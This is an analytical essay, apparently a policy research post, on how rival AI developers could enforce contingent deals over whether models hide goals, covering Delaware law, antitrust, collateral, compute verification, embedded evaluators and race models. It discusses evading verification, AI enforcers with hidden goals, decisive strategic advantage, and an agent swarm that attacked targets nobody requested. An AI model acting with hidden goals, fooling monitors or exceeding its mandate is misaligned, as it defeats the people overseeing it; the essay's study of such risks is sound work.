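B's directors might argue they had no power to make the promise. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where the board has the duty to manage the company. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), Delaware's supreme court held that a contract can't require directors to violate their duties to shareholders. In *Quickturn* (1998), it struck down a takeover defense that would have kept a newly elected board from using one of its powers for six months.

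This argument is probably weak against an ordinary commercial contract. Companies often make promises they later regret, and courts usually respect a board's judgment if it was informed and honest at the time of signing. The argument would be stronger if A had a veto over most of B's business. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to give such vetoes to its shareholders by contract, so A would be safer if it held shares in the company that runs the project. Even then, the directors owe their usual duties. If the system makes up nearly all of B's assets, B may also need a shareholder vote to transfer it, and A should insist on that vote before signing.

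Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty makes it easier to defend giving up profits for safety. But B's directors could use the same duty to justify keeping control, by arguing that the public would benefit more from wide deployment.

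### Income and votes that do not exist yet

A and B might want to trade shares of the wealth that advanced AI will create. But an escrow agent, who holds assets for both sides until a condition is met, can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. Forethought points out that in most common law countries, people generally can't transfer rights to income from a contract that nobody has made yet. For example, an American couldn't sell a share of some future government payout from resources in space. Even after the payout became certain, laws meant to protect people from bad bargains might limit the sale.

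Companies have more freedom than individuals to pledge future income. Lenders routinely take claims on a business's future revenue, so B could pledge part of its sales to A. The pledge would be worth little if B went bankrupt, moved its best technology elsewhere or became too powerful for a court to control. Forethought suggests the stakes could be bigger if people could trade future resources at auction, because each side could then stake wealth it already has and the winner could use that wealth to bid for those resources.

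Political influence is harder to trade. Most democracies ban the sale of votes, although Forethought notes that American voters can in effect legally swap them, and legislators do so all the time. Forethought knows of no precedent for swapping influence depending on how an uncertain fact turns out, but guesses that the law would allow it. Even if it does, a court might not compel anyone to vote as promised. Shareholders, however, can make binding agreements about how to vote their shares, which is another reason to build the transfer of control into a joint company's shares.

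### What earn-outs show

Buyers and sellers of companies have long signed contingent deals because they disagree about the facts. If the seller expects a new product to succeed and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on an earn-out, in which the buyer pays part of the price now and more if the product reaches a milestone. Each side likes the terms because it trusts its own forecast, as A and B do when they bet on F. The Delaware judge Travis Laster warned in 2009 that an earn-out often converts "today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome".

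Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum earn-out. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after a deal closes, reported in 2023 that earn-outs outside the life sciences had paid about 21 cents for each dollar available. Buyers could pay this little without cheating. If sellers think a milestone has an 80 percent chance of being met, buyers think it has a 20 percent chance, and the buyers are right, honest buyers will pay about a fifth of the money on average.

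But the buyer usually runs the business after the sale, so it can influence whether it will have to pay. Suppose success would earn the buyer $150 million, and an extra $50 million of work would raise the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent. The work is worth doing because it adds 0.4 × 150 = $60 million in expected earnings, more than it costs. If the buyer also owes the seller $100 million on success, it keeps only $50 million of the $150 million, and the same work adds 0.4 × 50 = $20 million. The buyer would then lose money by doing the work, so it does better to leave it undone.

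Courts do little to protect a seller's earn-out from the buyer's business decisions unless the contract restricts those decisions. In *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq* (2015), the contract forbade the buyer to act with the intent of reducing the earn-out. The sellers wanted a broader duty, but Delaware's supreme court refused to add one that they had failed to get in negotiations. A buyer under such a contract can make ordinary business decisions that it knows will hurt the seller's chances of receiving the earn-out.

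Auris Health's sellers had negotiated a stronger promise. Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical robot company in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached certain milestones. It promised to put as much effort into the robots as into its own priority devices. After a trial, a Delaware judge found in 2024 that Johnson & Johnson had made Auris's main robot compete with another of its robot projects and then combined the two, which set Auris's robot back. The judge also found that Johnson & Johnson had committed fraud over one of the milestones, and awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

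In January 2026, Delaware's supreme court upheld most of this decision but sent the case back for a new calculation of damages. It disagreed with the trial judge about one milestone, which required a particular kind of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency later required a different route for the robot. The trial judge held that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued that route, but the supreme court ruled that the sellers could have foreseen the problem and had accepted the narrower wording.

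The case is encouraging for A in one respect, because it shows that a benchmark for best efforts can work even on a very technical project. B could promise to spend as much on looking for hidden goals as on making its best-selling model reliable, and its budgets and internal messages would show whether it had. A would find a breach harder to prove if the promise only held B to what similar companies would do. In another Delaware case from 2024, the drug company Cephalon won under such a standard after it stopped developing a drug for one of the diseases covered by its earn-out.

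The appeal suggests that if A and B name a specific test for hidden goals as their trigger, and researchers later find that models can fool it, a judge may refuse to substitute a better one. A ruling could also come too late to be useful. The sellers of Auris sued in 2020 and were still waiting for a final figure more than five years later. They were claiming only money, which is as useful late as early once the court adds interest, but control of an AI system becomes less useful as the system becomes outdated.

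### When the deal itself may be illegal

B's best defense may be that the deal violated antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts don't apply this literally, because almost any contract restricts somebody. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

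If F is true, A will use its control to slow the project, so customers will get less than if A and B had kept competing. B could argue in court that the deal is an agreement to limit output. A would answer that they formed a real joint venture, pooling their models and computing power to build something neither could build alone. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to restrictions that such a venture needs in order to work. However, merging two leading AI programs could violate a separate law against mergers that substantially reduce competition. Another federal law guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures, but it generally doesn't protect terms that stop members from doing other research on their own. A and B would probably want such a term to prevent a secret race.

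Illegality doesn't always excuse a party from its promises. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions, arguing that the sale was part of a plan to keep onions off the market. The US Supreme Court made the buyer pay because selling onions for a fair price was lawful. But courts won't order an act that the law forbids. A might therefore recover payment for computing power it had supplied to B, yet fail to get an order stopping B from releasing a model.

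### Safety as a defense

Even under the rule of reason, A couldn't count on a judge accepting safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing otherwise.

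Felstead considers the argument that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who aren't party to any transaction. A court might be more lenient for that reason. The difference is real, but Felstead doubts it would reassure a company's lawyers, who would face years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss and possible suits by state attorneys general.

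*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes another route, in which a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association bars its members from building unsafe AI. A court might plausibly judge the body's rules under the rule of reason if they didn't directly affect prices or output and if they corrected a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire. The paper doesn't predict that the rules would survive. This route would also be of little use to A and B, because their deal directly affects how much one of them can produce.

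### The features that make a pause work

Felstead analyzes agreements to pause, including a scheme in which developers stop work on similar models after one of them fails a safety test. A pause is more likely to hold if the developers commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and penalize cheating. But these features also help prove that there was an agreement and what its terms were. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that fear of antitrust suits may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

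| How developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | What this means for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | A would have no promise to enforce |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still limits another's output | The auditor could enforce each contract |
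| They sign a formal agreement with one another | High, with a risk that courts treat it as illegal per se | A could sue B, but B could plead illegality |

The auditor version looks like the best compromise, but it may protect A and B less than it seems to, because courts can infer an agreement between competitors who each sign with the same middleman knowing that the others will. Verification adds a further risk, as Felstead wrote earlier in Lawfare that collaboration may face more legal uncertainty if it requires access to unreleased models and confidential safety research. This is another reason for an auditor to share only its verdict.

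The threat of triple damages can outweigh the gain from a deal even if a court is unlikely to award them. Suppose each developer expects to gain $500 million from the contingent deal, and customers could claim to have lost $1 billion. With a 20 percent chance of losing in court, the expected damages are 0.2 × 3 × $1 billion = $600 million. If the developers split this equally, each expects to pay $300 million and still comes out ahead. But in an antitrust case, the plaintiffs can collect the full amount from either defendant, which has no right to make the other contribute. A developer that expected to be the only one able to pay would refuse to sign, because the $600 million in expected damages exceeds its $500 million gain.

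### The lawsuit over slowing down

The first suit was filed before any developer had published a formal agreement to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for an industrywide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

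*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs ask for triple damages and an injunction, but don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Lobbying the government together is generally lawful, even for rivals.

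The case is less than three months old, and there is no known ruling on its merits. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public expressions of support amount to an agreement, because companies can lawfully respond to each other's statements as long as each makes its own decision. Their best evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but companies can cooperate on safety without promising to slow down. If A and B signed a contract, a plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that an agreement existed.

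### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei's essay had asked the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

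Altman may be right about much of the joint safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave more room for such work than the debate suggests. But sharing test results is very different from transferring control of a rival's best system. Even the waiver Amodei requested would cover only conversations, so A and B would need something much broader.

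Developers would be unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but in September the subscribers wrote that Congress had still enacted none. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found it suspicious that companies would ask for an exemption along with regulations that could keep out new competitors, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that he was giving a personal opinion. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. But by October the Trump administration was calling the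 request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, because they might then do the same for many other social goals. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

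The FTC and the Justice Department currently have no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the previous ones in the last weeks of the Biden administration, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and the institute asked them to include AI safety.

Several of the Chamber's experts favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A and B could request one before signing, but customers, like the plaintiffs in *Buist*, could still sue. Legislation would protect the developers better. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, obeying it clearly wouldn't be a conspiracy, though such a law is unlikely in the near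 term. The statute would let A and B slow down together without a contract, but it wouldn't give A control of B's system.

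## Compliance without a court

A court order won't help A if B can ignore it. This could happen if F, the claim about hidden goals, turns out to be true while B is running the joint project and the system has already made B too powerful for any government to compel. A would have a similar problem if B were in a country whose courts refused to enforce the deal, or whose government wanted the system for itself. In all these cases, B will hand over control only if it expects to do better by complying than by refusing. A deal is self-enforcing when every party expects to do better by complying.

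### Future cooperation as a reason to comply

B may keep its word because it wants A's cooperation later. Suppose each developer earns 5 units a year while they cooperate and 3 a year if cooperation breaks down. B can break the deal at any time and take 9 units that year, but A will then never cooperate again. B would gain 4 units once and lose 2 in every later year. If B values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it keeps the deal as long as

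gain this year ≤ yearly loss afterward × δ / (1 − δ).

When δ is 0.9, the future losses are worth 2 × 9 = 18 units today, more than the 4 that B would gain by breaking the deal. When δ is 0.6, they are worth 3, so B breaks it.

This reasoning assumes that A can still withhold something from B after a breach. If the breach gives B a decisive strategic advantage, B might take all 10 units every year from then on. It would gain 4 units this year and 5 in every later year, worth 49 in total when δ is 0.9, with no later losses. A more patient B therefore has a stronger reason to cheat, unlike in the first case, where patience kept it honest.

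Even a modest chance of winning outright can make it worthwhile to break a deal. Suppose a breach might give B all 10 units a year, and otherwise ends cooperation as before. If δ is 0.9, B does better by breaking the deal once its chance of winning outright exceeds about 22 percent. Forethought points out that states often keep international agreements to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions, but neither concern would matter much to a state that could win everything by reneging.

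### Putting up collateral

B could also put up collateral, meaning something valuable that it loses if it breaks the deal. If B is neutral about risk and keeps its gain even when A detects the breach, the collateral deters B only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

If B would gain 100 from a breach and A has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the penalty has to be above 125 to deter B. A much smaller penalty is enough if A can detect the breach in time to stop B from gaining anything.

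| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if B keeps the gain | Penalty needed if detection prevents the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105 | 5 |
| 80% | 125 | 25 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 20% | 500 | 400 |

Early detection always lowers the necessary penalty by 100, which is the whole gain. So A should care more about noticing a forbidden training run in its first week than about proving it conclusively a year later.

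False alarms increase the collateral required. Suppose B keeps its gain, A detects 80 percent of breaches, and B has a 5 percent chance of losing its collateral by mistake even if it is honest. Being honest now lowers B's risk of losing the collateral by only 75 percentage points, so the collateral has to rise to about 133 units. If B is honest, it would still expect to lose nearly 7 units to false alarms.

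Somebody also has to be able to collect the penalty. If B has a 50 percent chance of escaping it after A detects the breach, the penalty has to double, from 125 to 250. If B is certain to escape, no penalty is large enough.

### Promises from a party that may come to dominate

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for governments, asking how the United States could persuade rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. If rivals don't believe this, they may attack before the United States gains that lead.

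In their basic model, an aggressive state keeps such a promise only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. This is the collateral condition when detection is certain. An aggressive state would make the same promise as a restrained one, because both want to avoid an early attack. Rivals therefore learn nothing about a state's intentions from the promise, and it reassures them only by increasing what the state would lose by breaking it.

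Patell and Guest concluded that money spent upfront is poor reassurance. B might spend $1 billion on a joint safety institute to show good faith, but once it had paid, breaking the deal would be just as profitable as before. An aggressive B would also have the most to gain from keeping A calm until it was too late.

Patell and Guest also noted that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a party with very powerful AI, and that intentions change. B's chief executive may sincerely plan to hand over control and then lose the job, or come to enjoy being in charge. Public embarrassment may not be much of a deterrent either. Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit, and B's shareholders might be just as forgiving.

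They still saw some value in modest steps by the United States, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over the use of force, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. They thought each step would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might be enough. B could similarly require its independent directors' approval for any refusal to hand over control. That would provide some protection against a new chief executive, but little against a board that had changed its mind.

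### Checking whether B has complied

A penalty is useless unless A can tell whether B has broken the deal. Proving F means finding out a model's goals, but after a ruling on F, A mainly needs to know what B has done, such as whether B has stopped training larger models and given up its copies of the joint model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide A's task into confirming that B's declared computing follows the rules and confirming that B isn't doing large-scale computing it hasn't declared. They describe six largely independent ways to check. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

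The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, determined states could get around the hardware methods. The researchers found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

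*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would learn where the chips were, but not what they were computing. They also couldn't inspect a data center they didn't know about, so Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret sites.

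An auditor can also check how a data center's chips have been used. Suppose the deal forbids training runs that need more than 2 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Developer B has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. B declares how it used them, and the auditor confirms 6.6 million, partly by rerunning samples of the declared work. The remaining 600,000 chip-hours aren't enough for a forbidden run, but if the same amount goes unexplained every month, the total after four months is 2.4 million, which is enough.

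The auditor would have to repeat B's work in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". They also warned that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many smaller sites, so auditors might have to monitor those too. Even perfect accounts wouldn't show that B's models were harmless, because a better training method might produce a dangerous model within the limit. More generally, Baker and colleagues note that somebody must separately work out whether a technical rule achieves its purpose.

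**Chip-based guarantees.** A secure processor attached to each AI chip could report what the chip had done and block forbidden uses. This would let A prevent some breaches as well as detect them. But A and B would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could adapt an existing design after a joint review, or create a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each side could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure protecting the mechanism that compares the outputs.

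Rivals would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to be about 158 to offset a gain of 100 from cheating. Testing one device in 300 would raise the chance to about 96 percent and lower the required penalty to about 104.

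The processors would provide no information about older chips that lacked them, so the parties would have to register those chips separately. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the technology in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might still take "several years" to be ready.

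Developers have already begun embedding outside evaluators in their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing, employee-like access without waiting for other companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had started to receive this access by October 15. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six evaluators, who have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

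People inside a company can see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. It cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Testing the final model couldn't have caught this because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right. An evaluator inside B could find out within days whether B had stopped training a model.

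The evaluator might still miss a project that B hid from most of its own staff, and couldn't force B to do anything. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. As Gyges objected, Anthropic can revoke the authority it gives METR. Anthropic can also require METR to remove some sensitive findings from its reports. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on that information. Under the same terms, A would at least know that B was withholding something important.

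A and B could go further and treat any obstruction of the evaluators as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that international agreements can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, even if nobody proves what the refusing party was hiding. B would then lose its collateral if it expelled the evaluators.

The imprecise safety claims that Cotra criticized would be a serious problem for a promise to build only safe models. They matter less for a promise to stop a particular training run, so A should ask for that kind of promise where it can.

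### Keeping the balance and holding hostages

Once A can detect a breach, it needs a way to make B worse off for it. Keeping the two developers' power in balance would make a single breach less likely to end the contest. Forethought suggests that each side might also give the other a way to disable its systems, so that either would need a much larger lead to profit from breaking the deal. Nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections to check a similar balance, but a new training method is easier to hide than a missile.

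A third party could also hold some of B's assets. Patell and Guest discuss three problems with this. The first is when to return the assets, because B could behave well until it got them back and then break the deal. They suggest using chips, which B could leave indefinitely in a country it doesn't control while continuing to use them remotely. If B broke the deal, the host country could seize or destroy them.

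The right amount of collateral is also hard to choose. Suppose B puts up $20 billion when a breach would earn it $15 billion. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger, a breach might earn B $150 billion, and the collateral would no longer deter it. B would have to keep adding collateral as the potential gain from a breach grew. Finally, a very powerful B might take the assets back by force. It would have to do this the moment it broke the deal, before the host could react, which would be harder than breaking the deal alone.

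After a breach, the host should give the chips to A rather than destroy them, so that A has no reason to call off the punishment. B would also need protection against the host, which might falsely claim a breach to keep the chips. Spreading the chips among several countries and requiring an independent panel to confirm a breach could solve this, but it would also give B more time to take them back.

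### AI systems that carry out the terms

A and B could instead let AI systems impose the penalties. Forethought suggests that each side could authorize an AI system to retaliate, even when retaliation no longer made sense because the breach had already happened. As long as neither side could switch the system off, the threats would remain in force even if both sides would rather drop them. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders were dead. An AI system could be much less crude and respond to a small violation with a small penalty.

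B could also bind itself by letting an AI system lock its most valuable models or cut power to its data centers if B refused to hand over control. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. Any participant could complain of a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would then return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. European governments used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. An automatic penalty still depends on the people who carry it out. An AI system with direct control of B's data centers would avoid that weakness.

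But this control would make mistakes very damaging. If the system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, there would be an 18 percent chance of at least one within 20 years. The developers could add a way to cancel a penalty, but a powerful B might use it to escape a penalty it deserved.

A would also have to make sure that B's enforcement system did what B claimed. Forethought acknowledges that this only moves the problem of observing B back by one step. Simple limits are easier to check than judgments about fault. Patell and Guest make this point about weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. It is hard for a machine to determine who attacked first, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. It is much easier for a weapon to detect its location and stay disabled outside its own country. Similarly, it should be easier for A to verify that the joint system runs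 only in agreed data centers than to verify that it will always detect a breach.

B might also build a new system without the restrictions. Patell and Guest consider requiring AI systems to refuse to help build any successor that lacks them, but they think this would be extremely difficult. It could also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in the original restrictions.

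For A and B, the biggest problem is that an AI enforcer, like an AI arbiter, may have hidden goals if F is true. It might then ignore B's breach or use its powers for something else. Scher and Thiergart thought that with a few years of research, developers could probably make the AI systems of 2024 refuse to violate agreements, but that this might be extremely hard with more capable systems. A simpler system with only a few fixed powers would be safer, though B might find it easier to fool.

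### A joint enforcer

Forethought also considers having the United States and China jointly create an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country from breaking their deal. Historically, this would not have worked, because great powers would have tried to capture any force strong enough to control them. Forethought thinks the risk of capture might matter much less if AI systems ran the force, because both sides could design and inspect the systems and make them resistant to tampering. That hope is reasonable only if people can reliably tell what goals such systems have, which they may not be able to do if F is true.

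Two companies could enforce their agreement through a joint body with power over their chips, rather than with an army. For example, the chips might work only with a license that the body renewed every month. If renewal required both companies' consent, company A could shut down company B at will, but if a shutdown required both to consent, B could break the agreement and then block the shutdown. The body would therefore need an independent member with the deciding vote, and each company would try to influence that member.

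Somebody also has to oversee the enforcer. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. This makes abuse less likely but slows enforcement, which matters a lot when one party is close to a decisive advantage. A and B could let the body suspend a suspicious training run immediately but require a larger majority to transfer control permanently, because B would lose only some time in a mistaken suspension but could lose its whole system in a mistaken transfer.

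### Merging the projects

If A and B shared a single project, B would have no separate system to break away with. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI together instead of racing. It also suggests that rivals could gradually combine functions they now perform separately, so that they come to depend on each other. Members of the European Union did this with trade, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make conflict less likely. A member can still leave, as Britain did, though its departure took years and was expensive.

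A merger reduces how much A has to check, because A's engineers would work alongside B's on the same system every day instead of monitoring everything in B's data centers. They would still have to look for a secret project, and a third developer could still overtake both. Companies would also face the antitrust problems of combining two leading AI programs.

The merged project still needs a way to transfer control after a ruling on F. Suppose the system works only when A and B both enter a key. If F is true and B refuses to cooperate, A can withhold its key to prevent deployment, which is part of what it wanted, but it can't repair the models without B. If F is false and A refuses to cooperate, B can't deploy anything. Requiring both keys therefore protects the developer that wants caution better than the one that wants to go ahead.

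B might accept this if A also put up collateral that it would lose if it withheld its key after a ruling that F was false. A third party could instead hold a spare copy of each key and release it to whichever developer won the ruling. But A would have to trust the third party not to give B the spare early, and B might have learned to run the system without a key.

### How reliable compliance has to be

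A can gain from the deal without being certain that B will comply. Suppose both developers think F is 50 percent likely, and control is worth 3 to A if F is true. If B runs the project and would hand over control with probability k, the full contingent deal is worth ½ × 3 × k = 1.5k to A. Racing is worth 1 to A, so A should sign if it thinks B is more than two thirds likely to comply. If A thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it expects 0.75 from the deal and is better off racing.

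Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about states. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them, they would be very hard to reassure. But real governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it. They may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only has to hold until then. Suppose a rival rates the harm from a preventive war at 30 and the harm from domination by the United States at 100. It would attack only if it thought domination was more than 30 percent likely. Measures that lowered its estimate from 40 to 25 percent would prevent the war, even though they left the rival with a lot of doubt.

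Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, but more hopeful than not, partly because several kinds of enforcement can work together. If each of three independent safeguards had a 35 percent chance of making B comply, the chance that at least one worked would be about 73 percent, which is enough for A to sign. But the safeguards may not be independent. If two of them relied on AI systems that would have hidden goals whenever F was true, both could fail exactly when B owes A control. A would then be relying on one safeguard with a 35 percent chance of success, and should refuse the deal.

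## What contingent deals would do to the race

The prospect of a deal could change what A and B do long before either has to comply with it. If they expect to share control, they have less reason to rush, but they may also start competing for a better share.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

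A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), capped at 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. The table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as having the highest capability instead of the lowest.

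| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

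### What sharing the prize would change

Suppose A and B know each other's capabilities, A leads by 0.4, and enmity is 1. A chooses a safety level of only 0.4. B could then overtake A only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so B doesn't try. A expects 0.4 from the race and B expects 0.

Suppose they agree that the winner will give the loser three eighths of the prize. A can then take every precaution. B would have to cut its safety to 0.6 to overtake A, and it would then expect 0.6 × ⅝ = 0.375, the same as it gets for losing. A now expects 0.625, which is much better than before, even though it gives away more than a third of the prize.

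*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a deal in which the winner of the race gives part of the prize to good causes. In a typical race between two firms, both would pledge the whole prize if they considered the donations at most 40 percent as bad as a disaster. As the race became more dangerous, firms would accept causes they liked less. A firm that knew it was ahead would want to weaken a strong pledge but would usually still prefer that pledge to none. The exception is a firm so far ahead that it can take every precaution and still win, because sharing the prize would not make it any safer.

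A and B's contingent deal could reduce the pressure even further. If the winner complies, control would depend on whether F, the claim about hidden goals, is true, and not on who finishes first. Suppose F is 50 percent likely, each developer values control equally whether or not F is true, and a winner that owes its rival control hands it over two thirds of the time. The winner then expects two thirds of the prize and the loser one third. With the same lead of 0.4, A would choose a safety level of 0.8, twice as high as without a deal. A promise that might be broken can therefore make the race much safer, at least in a model where capabilities are fixed and developers can't respond to the deal in other ways.

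### Pausing only if the other does

A and B may both want to pause but refuse to pause alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A prefers to pause if it is sure that B will pause, and to race if it is sure that B will race. With these numbers, A pauses only if it thinks the probability that B will pause is above two thirds. Good monitoring lowers that threshold. If A could spot a cheating rival early enough to get 1.5 instead of 0, it would pause at any probability above one third.

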